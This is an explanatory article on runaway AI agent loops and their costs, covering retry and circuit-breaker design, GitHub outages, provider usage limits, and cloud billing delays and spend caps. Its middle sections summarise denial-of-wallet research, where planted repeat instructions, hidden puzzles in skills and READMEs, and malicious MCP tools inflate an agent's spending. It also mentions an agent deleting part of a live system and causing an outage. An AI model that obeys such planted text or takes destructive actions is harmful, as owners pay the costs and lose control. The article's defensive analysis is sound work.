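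GitHub reported that during an outage on August 6, 2026, machines that run automated jobs got stuck retrying jobs that were no longer valid. This slowed recovery from the incident, which lasted nearly 11 hours. During another outage eleven days later, engineers helped stop Copilot retries by answering with code 403, "forbidden", and then gradually letting traffic back in. The clients presumably treated 403 as a final error rather than one to retry.

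If an error may be temporary, the client should wait before trying again and wait longer after each failure. Engineers call this exponential backoff. They add randomness, known as jitter, so that clients that failed together don't all return together. A common rule for the wait before retry number i is:

wait = a random time between 0 and min(m, b · 2ⁱ⁻¹)

Here b is the base delay and m is the maximum. In its updated client libraries, AWS sets b to 50 milliseconds for brief faults and 1,000 milliseconds when a service has signaled the client to slow down. AWS scheduled these settings to become the default in November 2026. Without jitter, 10,000 clients that failed together and waited exactly one second would all retry at the same instant. Jitter that spread their retries across that second would reduce the rate to about ten per millisecond.

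A service can also use the Retry-After response header to specify how long the client should wait. The client should treat this as a minimum and still add a random delay. For an agent, the harness should wait before retrying. If it only passes the response to the model, the model may request the same call a few seconds later.

Backoff slows down each client but doesn't limit the total number of retries, so a service can also set a retry budget. Google gives the example of letting one process retry 60 times a minute, after which it doesn't retry failed requests. Conference slides from 2018, published by the engineers' association USENIX, suggest limiting retries to 10% of outgoing requests. Even if every request fails, a layer then sends at most 1/0.9, or 1.11, times its normal traffic. Three such layers multiply the load by at most 1.37 instead of 64.

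AWS gives each client 500 points for retries, which it calls tokens, though they have nothing to do with text. A retry after a brief fault now uses 14 points instead of 5, so 500 points cover 35 of these retries, down from 100, if nothing refills them. Failing quickly instead of retrying can make a program that keeps polling a service loop faster, so the updated libraries add a delay before the error for operations that wait for new messages. An agent that answers every error with another call could speed up in the same way.

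A circuit breaker stops all calls to a failing service, including first attempts:

1. While the service works, the breaker lets calls through and counts failures.
2. When failures pass a threshold, it blocks every call for a set time and returns an error immediately.
3. It then allows a trial call. If this succeeds, normal traffic resumes. If it fails, the breaker blocks calls again.

Amazon prefers retry budgets to circuit breakers, because a breaker can significantly delay recovery and makes a system switch between modes, which is hard to test. Agents are still a good reason to use a breaker, because they can reword a failed request. The reworded request looks like a first attempt, so a retry budget in the client library doesn't restrict it, but a breaker can count every failure from the same service, however the requests are worded. Services can also use breakers to protect themselves.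 On August 26, 2026, GitHub had no automatic breaker for an overloaded database, so engineers had to reduce traffic by hand, and GitHub acknowledges that they initially let too much through.

These limits don't work well if every layer applies them separately. Amazon generally retries at only one layer, and tianpan.co recommends no more than two or three retries across the whole system. For an agent, the best layer for retries is usually the client library, where a retry doesn't require another model call.

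### One agent with and without these limits

In *The Infinite Loop Problem*, Wu describes an agent at his startup that drafted emails to potential customers. It looked up each person through an outside service, received a rate-limit error (HTTP 429) and kept retrying. The team noticed after about 90 minutes and several hundred unnecessary calls. Wu puts the cost at almost $400, or very roughly a dollar a call. That is high, and he doesn't name the model or give the price of a lookup.

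Suppose a similar agent has 100 people to look up. Its client library and the gateway that forwards its requests each make three attempts, so each failed tool call sends nine requests. The agent tries up to ten wordings per person, and each pass takes ten seconds. With the limits in place, only the library retries, making up to three attempts and obeying Retry-After. The harness ends the run after five failed lookups in a row.

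| What is wrong | Without the limits | With the limits |
|---|---|---|
| Rate limit that resets after 60 seconds | 55 requests, 7 model calls | 2 requests, 1 model call |
| No permission to view one record | 90 requests, 10 model calls | 1 request, 1 model call |
| Lookup service down all day | 9,000 requests, 1,000 model calls | 15 requests, 5 model calls |

In the last case, the agent without limits runs for nearly three hours. If its context starts at 10,000 tokens and each failure adds 300, the input costs about $640 on Opus 5.5 at full price, or $33 with caching. With the limits, the input costs 21 cents at full price. The first row assumes that the service doesn't count rejected requests. If it does, the agent without limits may keep itself locked out indefinitely.

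Wu's fix allows three attempts per call, five failures per run and ten minutes in total. His sample code waits 1, 2 and 4 seconds regardless of the wait time the service specifies, so all three attempts would fail if the limit lasted a minute. It also treats every error except a 429 as permanent, including brief server faults. Even so, the cap on failures would have stopped his agent after less than a minute of waiting.

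### Usage limits and lockouts

Companies that sell access to models have also had to limit continuous use. In July 2025, Anthropic announced weekly limits on Claude subscriptions. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), the company said some users were running Claude Code "continuously in the background, 24/7", and one had consumed tens of thousands of dollars' worth of usage on a $200 plan. It expected the limits to affect fewer than 5% of subscribers. VentureBeat reports that the limits took effect on August 28, on top of the existing five-hour limits. According to Neowin, Anthropic also blamed account sharing and reselling, and Max subscribers could buy more usage at API prices.

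These statements don't show that runaway loops led to the limits, since an agent that runs all night may be doing what its owner wants. But on a flat subscription, the provider pays most of the cost of a runaway loop, and a weekly limit caps that loss. Under usage-based billing, the customer pays instead. GitHub chose usage-based billing for Copilot in 2026, according to *GitHub，被AI 打穿了* (宇航猿, 2026), a Chinese article about the strain agents put on the company.

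Rate limits sometimes block users whose agents are working normally. GitHub's *Degraded performance for Copilot Coding Agent* (2026) reports that a surge in traffic on February 9, 2026, exceeded an internal limit and caused errors for 154,000 users of Copilot's coding agent. GitHub fixed this by raising the limit. In another incident, which GitHub described in April, a bug applied one installation's rate limit to every user. It delayed about 84% of requests for new agent sessions, and waits reached 54 minutes instead of the usual 15 to 40 seconds. A client update had made the problem worse by sending three to four times as many requests to an internal service.

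There seems to be no public case in which a provider confirmed suspending an account because an agent was stuck in a loop. Neowin reports that many developers on Anthropic's $200 plan lost access after only a few requests and received no explanation, but it doesn't connect this to loops.

### Load on GitHub and other sites

The best public figures on agent traffic come from GitHub. The company began a plan to increase its capacity tenfold in October 2025, and by February 2026 it had decided it needed to design for thirty times its scale at the time. GitHub says the main reason is the rapid growth of agentic development. According to Xataka's *GitHub ha tenido que hacer algo a gran escala* (2026), agents that GitHub could detect wrote the first draft of more than 40% of pull requests in September 2026, up from 17% in March.

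The growth in commits (saved sets of changes) is harder to measure. GitHub's *The August 17 outage, and the work ahead* (2026) gives 2.9 billion a month, up from 1.4 billion in April. Kumari (2026), in *AI coding boom puts pressure on infrastructure as platforms expand capacity*, reports 7.38 billion for September. The jump is too large to be ordinary growth, so GitHub probably changed what it counts. The sources also disagree about earlier totals. 宇航猿 gives about 1 billion commits for all of 2025, while Xataka gives an earlier annual total of 12.9 billion. Xataka's total for the year to September 2026 is 34.3 billion, 2.7 times its earlier figure. This is a safer estimate of growth than the fourteenfold increase 宇航猿 projects.

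These figures don't separate useful work from loops, but they suggest how a loop could add load to other services. Kumari reports GitHub's estimate that each push (an upload of commits) can trigger thousands of reads by automated tests and security scans. An agent that pushes a failed fix every five minutes for eight hours would make 96 pushes. If each push triggered 2,000 reads, the loop would cause 192,000 reads.

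Agents don't cause every overload. GitHub attributed the August 17 outage to its own failure to add capacity in time, and Xataka notes that the company did not directly blame agents. GitHub also reported scraping attacks during that outage and suspected a botnet behind a search failure in April. Scrapers and training crawlers copy material in bulk, whereas an agent usually fetches what it needs for a task. GitHub has since announced that it may require users to sign in for some downloads of public code during unusual traffic, but it didn't identify agents as the cause. Much less public evidence distinguishes agents from crawlers at package registries, volunteer-run projects and small websites.

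In *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, Halamish and Tokarev (2026), researchers at the security company Cyera, list 30 service disruptions among 137 cases of real-world damage. They mention services "brought down by runaway agent loops" but don't name any, so readers can't trace the claim to a primary source. The outage they do describe, a 13-hour failure at AWS, began when an agent deleted and recreated part of a live system.

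The other totals are inconsistent, with 10 cases of financial harm in the chart and 19 in the text. A language model also did the initial sorting, which people then reviewed. The 30 disruptions include faulty navigation and robotaxis that stopped in traffic, so loops may account for only a few of them.

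## Attackers who make an agent spend

A denial-of-wallet attack runs up its victim's usage-based bill. The service can keep working while its owner pays for the extra use, whereas an ordinary denial-of-service attack floods a service with requests until it stops responding. If a shop's support agent costs 10 cents per conversation, a script that starts a conversation every ten seconds would add $864 a day to the shop's bill, and real customers might never notice a delay.

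*Persistent Billable State* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) traces the formal definition to earlier research on serverless computing, where a cloud provider supplies as much capacity as a program needs at any moment and bills the customer for it. A flood of requests therefore raises the bill instead of crashing the program. Agents can multiply the bill further, because a single cheap request can lead to hundreds of model calls.

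An attacker without access to the victim's account can still drive up an agent's spending by sending it requests if it is open to the public, planting text on a page it will read, or controlling a tool it uses. The nine-day exchange between Ash and Flux also began with a request from someone who wasn't their owner, though the researchers had arranged it.

### OWASP's "Unbounded Consumption"

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, includes denial of wallet under the tenth risk in its 2025 list of the ten main risks for language-model applications. OWASP's *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption* defines the risk as an application letting users make "excessive and uncontrolled inferences", meaning calls to the model. The risk also covers overloading a service and copying a model by collecting large numbers of its answers.

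Eight of the fifteen recommended controls could limit the cost of an agent:

- reject inputs above a reasonable size
- limit how many requests each user can make in a given period
- stop any one user or request from taking too large a share of resources
- set time limits on expensive operations and slow them down
- restrict the model's access to networks, internal services and APIs
- log resource use and look for unusual patterns
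- keep part of the service running under heavy load
- limit the number of queued actions and the total number of actions

The other seven mostly protect the model itself, for example by watermarking its output, hiding its token probabilities or controlling who can access its files.

Limiting requests doesn't help much if one request can start a long run. Of the fifteen measures, the limit on total actions is the closest to a hard limit on an agent, and none explicitly caps tokens or money.

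OWASP (2026) published a new edition of its LLM Top 10 on August 3. According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a summary by a company that sells security software, Unbounded Consumption rose from tenth place to sixth. The entry now focuses on attackers who can trigger expensive computation at almost no cost to themselves. The recommended defenses are spending caps, token-counting controls, and circuit breakers for agents.

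The higher rank doesn't show that such attacks have become more common. OWASP based three-quarters of the ranking on a vote among practitioners and one-quarter on 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases. Invicti doesn't report how many of those incidents involved unbounded consumption.

### Instructions to repeat an action

The simplest attack adds an instruction to repeat something. In *Breaking Agents*, Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2024) appended a short instruction to repeat the previous action many times, and measured how often the agent failed across 144 simulated tasks. A language model simulated the agent's tools.

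| Model | Tasks failed normally | Tasks failed with the added instruction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 15.3% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4 | 9.1% | 32.1% |
| Claude-2 | 10.5% | 88.1% |

The abstract reports failure rates above 80% "in multiple scenarios", meaning the share of tasks that the agents failed, including some they would have failed anyway. The researchers tried to keep an agent repeating itself until it reached its maximum number of steps. They didn't measure tokens or money, so the rates don't show how many agents ran up large bills. An agent with a low maximum could fail every task at little cost.

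The attack's success also depended heavily on where the instruction appeared. The researchers built two working agents, one to handle Gmail messages and one to analyse data files. When the instruction was part of the user's own request, the attack succeeded in 90% of cases with the Gmail agent and 85% with the data agent. When it was inside an email or data file that the agent read, the rates were 20% and 0%. An outsider who can only plant text would therefore have succeeded much less often than the headline figure. The high rates apply to an attacker who can talk to the agent directly, as anyone can with a public support agent.

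A planted email was better at making the Gmail agent take one wrong action, such as sending a message, and did so in 60% of cases. An attacker may not need a loop if a single action is expensive enough.

Loops could also spread between agents. The Gmail agent looped in 80% of cases when it received results from a data agent the attacker controlled, and in 30% when the attacker's agent was another Gmail agent.

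When asked to check each instruction for harm, the model caught none of the looping instructions, although it caught at least 84% of instructions to steal data or cause direct harm. A request to repeat an action looks innocent, and many legitimate tasks include one. When asked specifically about causing malfunctions and shown the whole request, the model caught 20% of the looping instructions.

All three models in these tests are now several generations old. GPT-4 resisted the attacks better than GPT-3.5-Turbo, so current models may well resist them better still. The later attack studies described below used different methods, so their results can't show whether they do.

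### Puzzles that lengthen the reasoning

Planted text can also raise the cost of a single call. In *OverThink*, Kumar, Roh and colleagues (2025) hid an unrelated puzzle in material that a reasoning model would read while answering a question. The model solved the puzzle in its reasoning, which users often can't see, and then answered the original question as usual. This makes the attack harder to notice than a loop that prevents the agent from finishing.

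Puzzles that people find easier can make a model use more tokens than harder ones. A Sudoku took three early reasoning models 21,080 tokens on average, while problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad took 8,923. Kumar and colleagues suggest that models keep going when a task has many small steps they can check, because they can find mistakes and go back. The researchers then had a language model propose variations and kept those that produced the longest reasoning.

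Researchers tested a general-purpose version of the attack on nine models. The table shows average reasoning tokens on two sets of factual questions, with and without the puzzle.

| Model | FreshQA | SQuAD |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 570 → 7,150 | 160 → 7,440 |
| o3-mini | 560 → 2,180 | 140 → 4,900 |
| GPT-5 | 560 → 3,610 | 150 → 2,940 |
| Claude 3.7 | 340 → 1,710 | 140 → 2,870 |

Accuracy changed by no more than five percentage points in any of these cases. The largest increase was 46-fold, for o1 on SQuAD, compared with 13-fold on FreshQA. It wrote about 7,300 extra tokens on SQuAD and 6,600 on FreshQA, so the multiples differ mostly because it normally reasoned so little about SQuAD questions.

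At $20 per million output tokens, the price used earlier for Opus 5.5, 7,300 tokens cost about 15 cents, so a single poisoned answer does little harm. A page that agents read 10,000 times a day could cause almost $1,500 of extra reasoning a day, but that cost would be spread across everyone whose agent read it. To hurt a particular company, the attacker would need to plant the puzzle where that company's agent reads most often, such as in its support tickets.

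A revised version of the paper includes newer models. Claude Fable 5, from June 2026, wrote about 3,900 reasoning tokens under attack, compared with 1,710 for Claude 3.7. Kumar and colleagues conclude from this, and from GPT-5's increase over o3-mini on FreshQA, that newer generations are more vulnerable. But on SQuAD, GPT-5 wrote fewer tokens under attack than o3-mini, and the older o1 wrote more than GPT-5 on every set of questions. The Fable 5 comparison also uses only totals under attack, so some of the increase could come from the model reasoning longer about everything. It is safer to conclude only that newer models haven't become immune.

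The researchers also put puzzles into the files that coding agents read, including skills and the introductory README files of software projects. Poisoned skills had the largest effect. Reasoning increased 4.3 times in Codex with GPT-5.4, 2.8 times in Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5, and 12.7 times in OpenCode, an open-source agent, with Kimi K2.6. The abstract gives a maximum of 17 times, which doesn't match these results. The increase in reasoning understates the effect on Claude Code, whose output rose from about 2,500 tokens to 10,500. The agents wrote extra files to solve the puzzles, but the programs they delivered still passed every test.

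Three commercial or open-source filters for malicious prompts didn't flag the attack. Having a model paraphrase the retrieved text first worked better. For the general-purpose attack, it reduced the reasoning from 3,710 tokens to 250, fewer than the 540 the model used without an attack. But accuracy was 50%, compared with 60% for the unattacked model, and the paraphrase requires another model call. A thinking budget would limit the damage in every case. If the harness chooses the budget automatically, Kumar and colleagues recommend basing it on the user's question alone, because the planted text might otherwise raise it.

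### Tools that inflate the history

A malicious tool can raise the cost of every later call. Many agents connect to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard, and the person running the agent may know little about who operates a tool. In *Beyond Max Tokens*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) changed only the text a tool server sent to the model and kept the tool's final result correct. The changes led agents into long chains of tool calls. Across six models, some runs exceeded 60,000 tokens, and the cost of a query rose by up to 658 times.

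Zhang, Xia and colleagues studied tools that pad their results. The padding stays in the history, so it causes the same quadratic growth as an ordinary long run. In 243 test runs, total input reached up to 14,293 times the input of the first call.

That multiple also doesn't show how much an attack costs. If the first call contained only 50 tokens, for example, 14,293 times as many would be about 715,000 tokens, or $2.86 of input on Opus 5.5. The most expensive attack in the tests cost $3.40 at list prices, compared with 2.5 cents for the most expensive normal run. This is still 136 times as much, and the attacker could repeat the attack in the next session.

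Deleting old results would remove the padding, but also information the agent needs. On 12 tasks that depended on earlier results, agents solved only 2 after deletion. With compressed results, they solved 10 or 11, depending on the provider.

The researchers also scanned 3,830 public code projects for MCP servers and connections, and found a visible safeguard against this kind of spending in only 71. This is weak evidence about how exposed agents are, because a malicious server wouldn't limit itself and the researchers argue that such limits belong in the harness.

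### How an attack differs from an accident

The bill looks the same whether or not someone caused it deliberately, and either way it can keep growing because no hard limit applies. The main difference is that an attacker can learn where the limits are.

Suppose a company investigates any session that costs more than $5. An accidental loop will probably exceed that limit and be noticed, but an attacker can start a thousand sessions that cost $4 each, for a total of $4,000. Zhang, Xia and colleagues designed one attack that works this way. The tool returns small results at first and increases their size cautiously as the calls continue, since each further call suggests that nobody has intervened. Other attacks of theirs vary the format of the results or spread the loop across several tools, which would defeat a check for identical calls.

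An attacker can also drive up an agent's spending while still letting it complete the task. An accidental runaway usually leaves the user without an answer, which gives them a reason to complain. In the tests by Kumar and colleagues and by Zhou and colleagues, the user could get a correct answer and never suspect anything.

Limits on each user are harder to avoid, though an attacker with many accounts can get around them. Planted text avoids them completely, because the requests come from the victim's real users. A spending cap on the owner's whole account limits the loss to a known amount, but an attacker can then use up the budget and make the agent unavailable to everyone, which is an ordinary denial-of-service attack.

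Even a cap on a single session involves this trade-off. When Zhang, Xia and colleagues capped sessions at 10 cents, an agent running on Mistral Small 4 completed 13 of 24 legitimate tasks. It completed 22 when the harness released more money only after evidence of progress. An attacker might try to fake that evidence, so the harness needs to check progress without relying on what the tool reports.

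Attackers can also exploit error recovery by making a tool fail repeatedly, if each failure gives the agent a new set of attempts. *Bounded Autonomy* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a single limit on all recovery attempts that nothing can reset during a run, along with a count of input and output tokens across all model calls.

### Evidence of real attacks

None of these studies documents anyone deliberately making another person's agent run up a bill outside a test. Such attacks may have gone unrecognised or unreported. OWASP's 2025 entry links to a security incident at the software company Sourcegraph, under a title about manipulated API limits and denial of service, but doesn't describe it as an attack on an agent. *Clawdrain* (2026), which studies malicious skills for OpenClaw, also notes that earlier research offers limited evidence about such attacks on deployed systems.

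API key theft is much better documented, but it is a different attack. The thief usually wants the computing power and sends requests directly to the provider, so the victim may not have an agent. Limits in an agent's harness don't help, because the thief's requests never pass through it.

In a September 2026 warning, Forcepoint, a data security company, treated accidental overspending and deliberate attacks together. According to TechRadar's *Cloud and AI bills looking a bit high?*, the company argued that one simple request can lead to hundreds of operations and that a badly configured agent can cause runaway costs without any attacker. Its example of an attack was someone using stolen credentials. Forcepoint recommended circuit breakers and separate budgets for API keys, users and teams. The advice is reasonable, but it comes from a vendor's analysis, and TechRadar reports no incidents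 or measurements showing how common the problem is. Forcepoint researcher Jyotika Singh gave a plausible reason why an attack could go unnoticed: "Security teams rarely watch cloud billing dashboards", while finance teams rarely look at how an agent works.

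## Runaway cloud bills before agents, and why billing alerts came too late

Cloud billing dashboards can show spending hours or even days late, so watching them more closely often wouldn't have helped. Cloud customers discovered this before agents became common, often while using serverless computing.

### How a function can trigger itself

In serverless computing, a developer uploads code, called a function, and chooses which events should run it, such as a new file or a web request. The provider charges for every run, so an unused function costs almost nothing, and the developer doesn't have to rent a server in advance. But a rented server also happens to limit a runaway program, which can't use more than that server's capacity, while a runaway function automatically gets more.

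Suppose a function makes a small copy of every photo that users upload:

1. A user saves a photo in a storage folder.
2. The new file triggers the function.
3. The function saves the small copy in the same folder.
4. The copy is also a new file, so it triggers the function again.

If each pass takes a second, one photo leads to 86,400 runs a day. If the function saves two copies in different sizes, the number of runs doubles with each pass, and the 20th pass alone has more than 500,000. The developer can prevent this by saving the copies in a folder that doesn't trigger the function.

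It is easy to create a runaway loop by mistake. AWS's *Use Lambda recursive loop detection to prevent infinite loops*, part of the documentation for Amazon's serverless service Lambda, says a common cause is giving the same value to the two variables that hold the code's source and destination. Good Tech Things' *The cloud billing risk that scares me most as a developer*, a newsletter post by a Google Cloud employee, calls runaway functions "distressingly common across all the clouds". AWS warns that they can cause unexpected charges but gives no amounts.

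### Bills from a test, a website and a training job

The startup Milkie Way ran up a bill of almost $72,000 in March 2020 while testing a program that collected web pages, as its founder describes in *How we accidentally burned $ 72,000 in two hours*. Each copy of the program read one page and sent a new request for every link it found, which started more copies. The program had no stopping condition and didn't check whether it had already visited a page, so two pages that linked to each other could keep it running forever. Google's Cloud Run service let up to 1,000 copies run at once by default.

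Running the copies was fairly cheap. Most of the money went on the database, which the program read 116 billion times at 6 cents per 100,000 reads, for a total of $69,600. At its peak, the program made about a billion reads a minute, which cost $600 a minute. The founder calculates that limiting the program to two copies would have made the bill 500 times smaller, or about $144.

He had set a budget of $7 and chosen a free plan for the database. Google automatically upgraded it to a paid plan, and the warning emails arrived the day after the test. His credit card had a limit of $100, so the payment failed and Google suspended his services, but this didn't limit what the company owed. The bill showed about $5,000 when he first looked, $15,000 five minutes later and almost $72,000 after two hours. Much of that rise was probably earlier spending that the billing system was still adding up, since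 he says it lagged by a day or more. Electropages' *How a Start-Up Received a $75,000 Bill* (2021) rounds the total up.

A customer can receive a large bill without a loop or even a fault in their code. In February 2024, the owner of a small website received a bill for $104,500 from Netlify, a hosting company that charges for heavy traffic. *How this Developer's Side Project racked up a $100k Cloud Bill* (2024) reports that the site had been on a free plan for four years. It normally had about 200 visitors a day and less than 10 GB of traffic a month. Netlify first suspected a deliberate flood of requests but later ruled this out.

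In a third case, the customer started a job and misjudged its price. *How a 4-Hour Overnight Fine-Tune for My Boyfriend Became a £11,550 Google* is a post by a student who trained a language model on a couple's chat history. The student expected the job to cost $150 to $200, which a $300 free credit would have covered, and set an alert at £5. The job ran for about four hours overnight, and the student learned of the £11,550 bill the next morning.

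### A spending cap that rose during an attack

A 2026 case shows how a customer can lose the protection of a real cap. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google Cloud customer wakes up to $18,000+ bill despite $7 budget*, Jesse Davies, an AI consultant in Australia, had set a budget of A$10 but woke up to a bill for A$25,672.86 (about US$18,392).

Months earlier, Davies had used Google AI Studio, a tool for building programs on Google's models, to publish a small program at a public web address. The program had access to his API key, the code that tells Google which account to charge. The attacker sent more than 60,000 requests to the address without ever obtaining the key, which Google's own software added to each request. By the time Davies saw the budget alert the next morning, Google had charged A$10,000 to his credit card. It charged another A$15,000 while he was talking to support.

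His account also had a cap that Google enforces. Google's *Billing* lists the caps for the Gemini API, which depend on how much the customer has paid in the past:

| Tier | How an account qualifies | Cap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Links an active billing account | $250 |
| 2 | Has paid $100, with at least 3 days since the first payment | $2,000 |
| 3 | Has paid $1,000, with at least 30 days since the first payment | $20,000 to $100,000 or more |

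Google upgrades accounts automatically and counts spending on all its cloud services, not only Gemini. Davies was in tier 2 when the attack began. Once the account passed $1,000, Google moved it to tier 3 without notifying him, which raised the cap at least tenfold. The attacker's spending seems to have given the account the payment history it needed for the higher cap.

Google's *Giving you more transparency and control over your Gemini API costs* presents automatic upgrades as a way to make things easier for customers whose use is growing. The upgrades probably help businesses that would otherwise have to request more capacity. But a cap that rises with spending gives little protection against runaway use. If the cap had stayed at $2,000, it might have prevented almost 90% of the bill.

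Attackers also steal keys directly. Tom's Hardware reports that a thief ran up $82,314.44 on an account that normally spent about $180 a month. The article cites one explanation from the security company Truffle Security, which is that Google's older API keys only identified a project, so developers had less reason to keep them secret. When a project's owner turns on the Gemini API, anyone with a copy of such a key can use it to run up AI charges.

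### Why the alerts came late

A cloud provider can't compare spending with a budget until its billing system has collected the usage records and applied the prices. A standard budget then sends a message, and someone has to read it and shut down the right service. The three largest providers warn customers about the delay:

| Provider | Stated delay | What a standard budget does |
|---|---|---|
| AWS | Budget data updates up to three times a day, usually 8 to 12 hours apart | Notifies the customer |
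| Google Cloud | Cost details usually arrive within a day but can take more than 24 hours | Emails at 50%, 90% and 100% of the budget by default |
| Microsoft Azure | Cost data usually arrives within 8 to 24 hours, and the budget check runs every 24 hours | Emails, normally within an hour of the check |

AWS adds that costs may pass the threshold before the notification goes out and continue rising afterwards. Microsoft's *Tutorial* on Azure budgets states, "Resources aren't affected, and your consumption isn't stopped." Google Cloud's *Create, edit, or delete budgets and budget alerts* explains that a monthly budget keeps counting for two days into the next month because some usage reports arrive late.

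Suppose a run costs r dollars an hour and a budget has a threshold of B dollars. If the alert arrives d hours after the run passes the threshold, and the owner takes another h hours to stop it, the total cost is:

B + r(d + h)

The accounting agent in the Mandiant case reportedly spent about $50,000 in under an hour. At $50,000 an hour, a run costs $400,000 if the alert arrives eight hours late, even if the owner then stops it immediately. If Azure's longest stated delays occur one after another, the alert arrives 49 hours late, and the run has cost $2.45 million by then.

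A lower threshold hardly helps at that speed. The run would pass a $10 threshold in less than a second and a $10,000 threshold in 12 minutes, so the lower threshold would save at most $9,990 of the $400,000.

Alerts work much better when the bill grows slowly. The eleven-day loop between two agents, if it really cost $47,000, averaged about $178 an hour. If an alert had arrived eight hours after spending crossed the threshold, the owner would have spent about $1,400 more by then, and the alert might have saved most of the money.

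Customers have had problems both with delayed alerts and with the time it takes to respond to them. In *charges exceed budget notifications by multiples*, an AWS customer received the first notification when charges were already several times the budget. In *URGENT*, a Google AI Studio user describes how the owner slept through three messages. An email at 2:59 a.m. warned that spending had reached 90% of the budget, another at 5:26 a.m. warned that it had reached 100%, and Google suspended the service at 7:12 a.m.

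Usage alarms can warn customers sooner than billing alerts because they don't wait for charges to be calculated. AWS recommends alarms for sudden rises in the number of function runs. Milkie Way's founder says that Google's monitoring service, which tracks usage, sends alerts after three or four minutes. At $600 a minute, four minutes would have cost his company $2,400. These alarms only notify someone unless the customer connects them to code that stops the service.

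### The argument over automatic shut-off

Customers have long been able to build a shut-off from budget alerts. An AWS budget can trigger a rule that stops an account from creating new resources. Google Cloud's *Disable billing usage with notifications* explains how to cut a project off from billing, which stops its services. Both methods depend on the same delayed billing data, and Google warns that its method doesn't guarantee spending will stay within the budget.

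Google now offers a built-in alternative. 武井, in *Spend cap budgetsで意図しない課金を防ぐ*, dates its announcement to April 2026 and its public preview to July 27. Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets* describes how it works:

- The customer sets a monthly cap for one service in one project. The eligible services are the Gemini API, Google's platform for enterprise agents, Cloud Run and Cloud Run functions.
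- Google estimates the cost from list prices, without waiting for the final bill. When the estimate passes the cap, it blocks new requests but lets requests already in progress finish.
- The block lasts until the start of the next month unless the customer lifts it. After the customer lifts it, the cap won't act again that month unless they also raise the amount.
- Stored data stays in place, and the customer still pays to keep it.

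The cap doesn't take effect immediately, and the customer pays for any spending above it. Google says the delay is about ten minutes for similar caps in AI Studio. At $50,000 an hour, a ten-minute delay costs about $8,300, while an eight-hour delay costs $400,000.

The limited list of services doesn't include Milkie Way's database, although database reads made up almost the whole bill. A cap on Cloud Run would have limited the reads only indirectly, by stopping the copies that made them. The rest of the bill was roughly $2,400. If that was all for Cloud Run and both costs grew in proportion, a $7 cap would have taken effect after about $200 of database reads. A ten-minute delay at peak speed would have added another $6,000.

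The main argument against shutting services down automatically is that an outage can cost more than the extra usage. A shop that suddenly becomes popular would go offline just when it has the most customers. A cap also gives attackers a way to take a service offline. Stored data costs money for as long as it exists, so a cap that stopped every charge would require the provider to delete it. Netlify's chief executive said he had always preferred to keep people's sites running, and many businesses would presumably agree.

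Critics reply that for small customers, a huge bill is a greater risk than an outage. In *Add automated kill switch or rate limiting to prevent excess billing*, a Netlify customer writes that they would be "perfectly happy" for their sites to go down after 100 GB of traffic. For the owner of a free site with 200 visitors a day, a few days offline does far less harm than a bill for $104,500. A reader of Tom's Hardware asks for prepaid credit instead, so that a stolen key could run up no more than $50 in charges.

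Google's new caps weaken the argument about data loss, because they block new usage without deleting anything. The risk of an outage remains, but it doesn't justify having no default cap on accounts that have never spent much. A business that expects a surge could raise or remove the cap in advance, whereas a beginner may not know that budgets don't stop spending. Google's customers still have to set up the caps themselves, while Netlify's chief executive said after the 2024 case that the company was changing its default so that free sites would never incur extra charges.

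### What happened to the bills

Three of the four customers did not have to pay, but none had a clear right to a refund.

| Case | Bill | Protection the customer had | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milkie Way, 2020 | Almost $72,000 | $7 budget | Google forgave the bill |
| Small website, 2024 | $104,500 | Free plan | Netlify offered to charge about $5,000, then charged nothing |
| Student's training job | £11,550 | £5 alert | A Google support representative declined to escalate the case |
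| Jesse Davies, 2026 | A$25,672.86 | A$10 budget and a cap that rose | Google waived the charge |

Publicity may have helped the customer get the full waiver. Netlify first offered a 95% discount, then waived the full bill after the customer's story had spread online. *Netlify billing horror story*, a thread on the company's forum, quotes the chief executive's announcement on Hacker News that the customer wouldn't have to pay. He also said Netlify had forgiven many bills that never became public, but gave no numbers.

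Milkie Way's founder got his refund before he published the story. He had worked at Google for six and a half years, but says he used the normal support process rather than personal contacts. Google took about ten days to respond and meanwhile suspended all his projects that used the same credit card. Davies needed several days to reach a person in customer support, and his bank reversed the payments that had gone through.

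These cases don't establish how often providers grant refunds, and customers shouldn't count on getting a refund. According to Google's documentation, customers are responsible for any spending above a cap that occurs before the system enforces it.

### How AWS detects loops in Lambda

For loops between functions, AWS has a hard limit that doesn't depend on billing data. It works much like the count of "Received" lines in email:

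1. An event, such as a new message in a queue, triggers a function. The event includes hidden tracing data with a counter.
2. If the function sends a new event, AWS's client library copies the tracing data to it and adds one to the counter.
3. When the same chain of events has triggered the function about 16 times, Lambda blocks the next run.
4. If the developer has set up a place for failed events, Lambda stores the blocked event there.

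In the photo example with one copy per pass, the loop would end after about 16 seconds instead of running all day. AWS turns detection on by default and doesn't charge for it. The email about a blocked loop can take up to 3.5 hours to arrive, but Lambda has already stopped the loop by then, so the delay does little harm.

When AWS launched loop detection, it covered only loops between functions, message queues and a notification service, so it would have missed the photo example (AWS, 2023). AWS later added support for S3, its file storage service, according to Colorkrew's *AWS Lambda and S3 Just Got Smarter*. By August 2026, AWS had extended loop detection to all its commercial regions (AWS, 2026).

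Lambda can't detect a loop that passes through an unsupported service. If a function writes to DynamoDB, one of AWS's databases, and the change triggers the function again, the loop continues. A loop also continues if the developer uses an old client library that doesn't update the counter.

The counter also appears to measure the length of a chain rather than the total number of runs, because each event carries its own count. If a function sends two new events each time, 16 passes allow 65,535 runs. If a web-page collector like Milkie Way's found ten links on every page, it could in theory reach more than a quadrillion runs. Lambda's limit on simultaneous runs would slow this down, but the loop counter alone wouldn't keep the cost low.

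Some useful programs look like loops too. A function might fetch one page of a long list and then send a message to trigger itself for the next page. With detection on, Lambda would stop it after about 16 pages. Developers can turn detection off, but AWS advises against designs that need it turned off, because a mistake could then make the function run without limit.

### What carries over to agents

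Like Milkie Way's program, an agent can keep finding more work with nothing outside it to end the run. The same delays in cloud billing apply when an agent rents machines or starts serverless functions.

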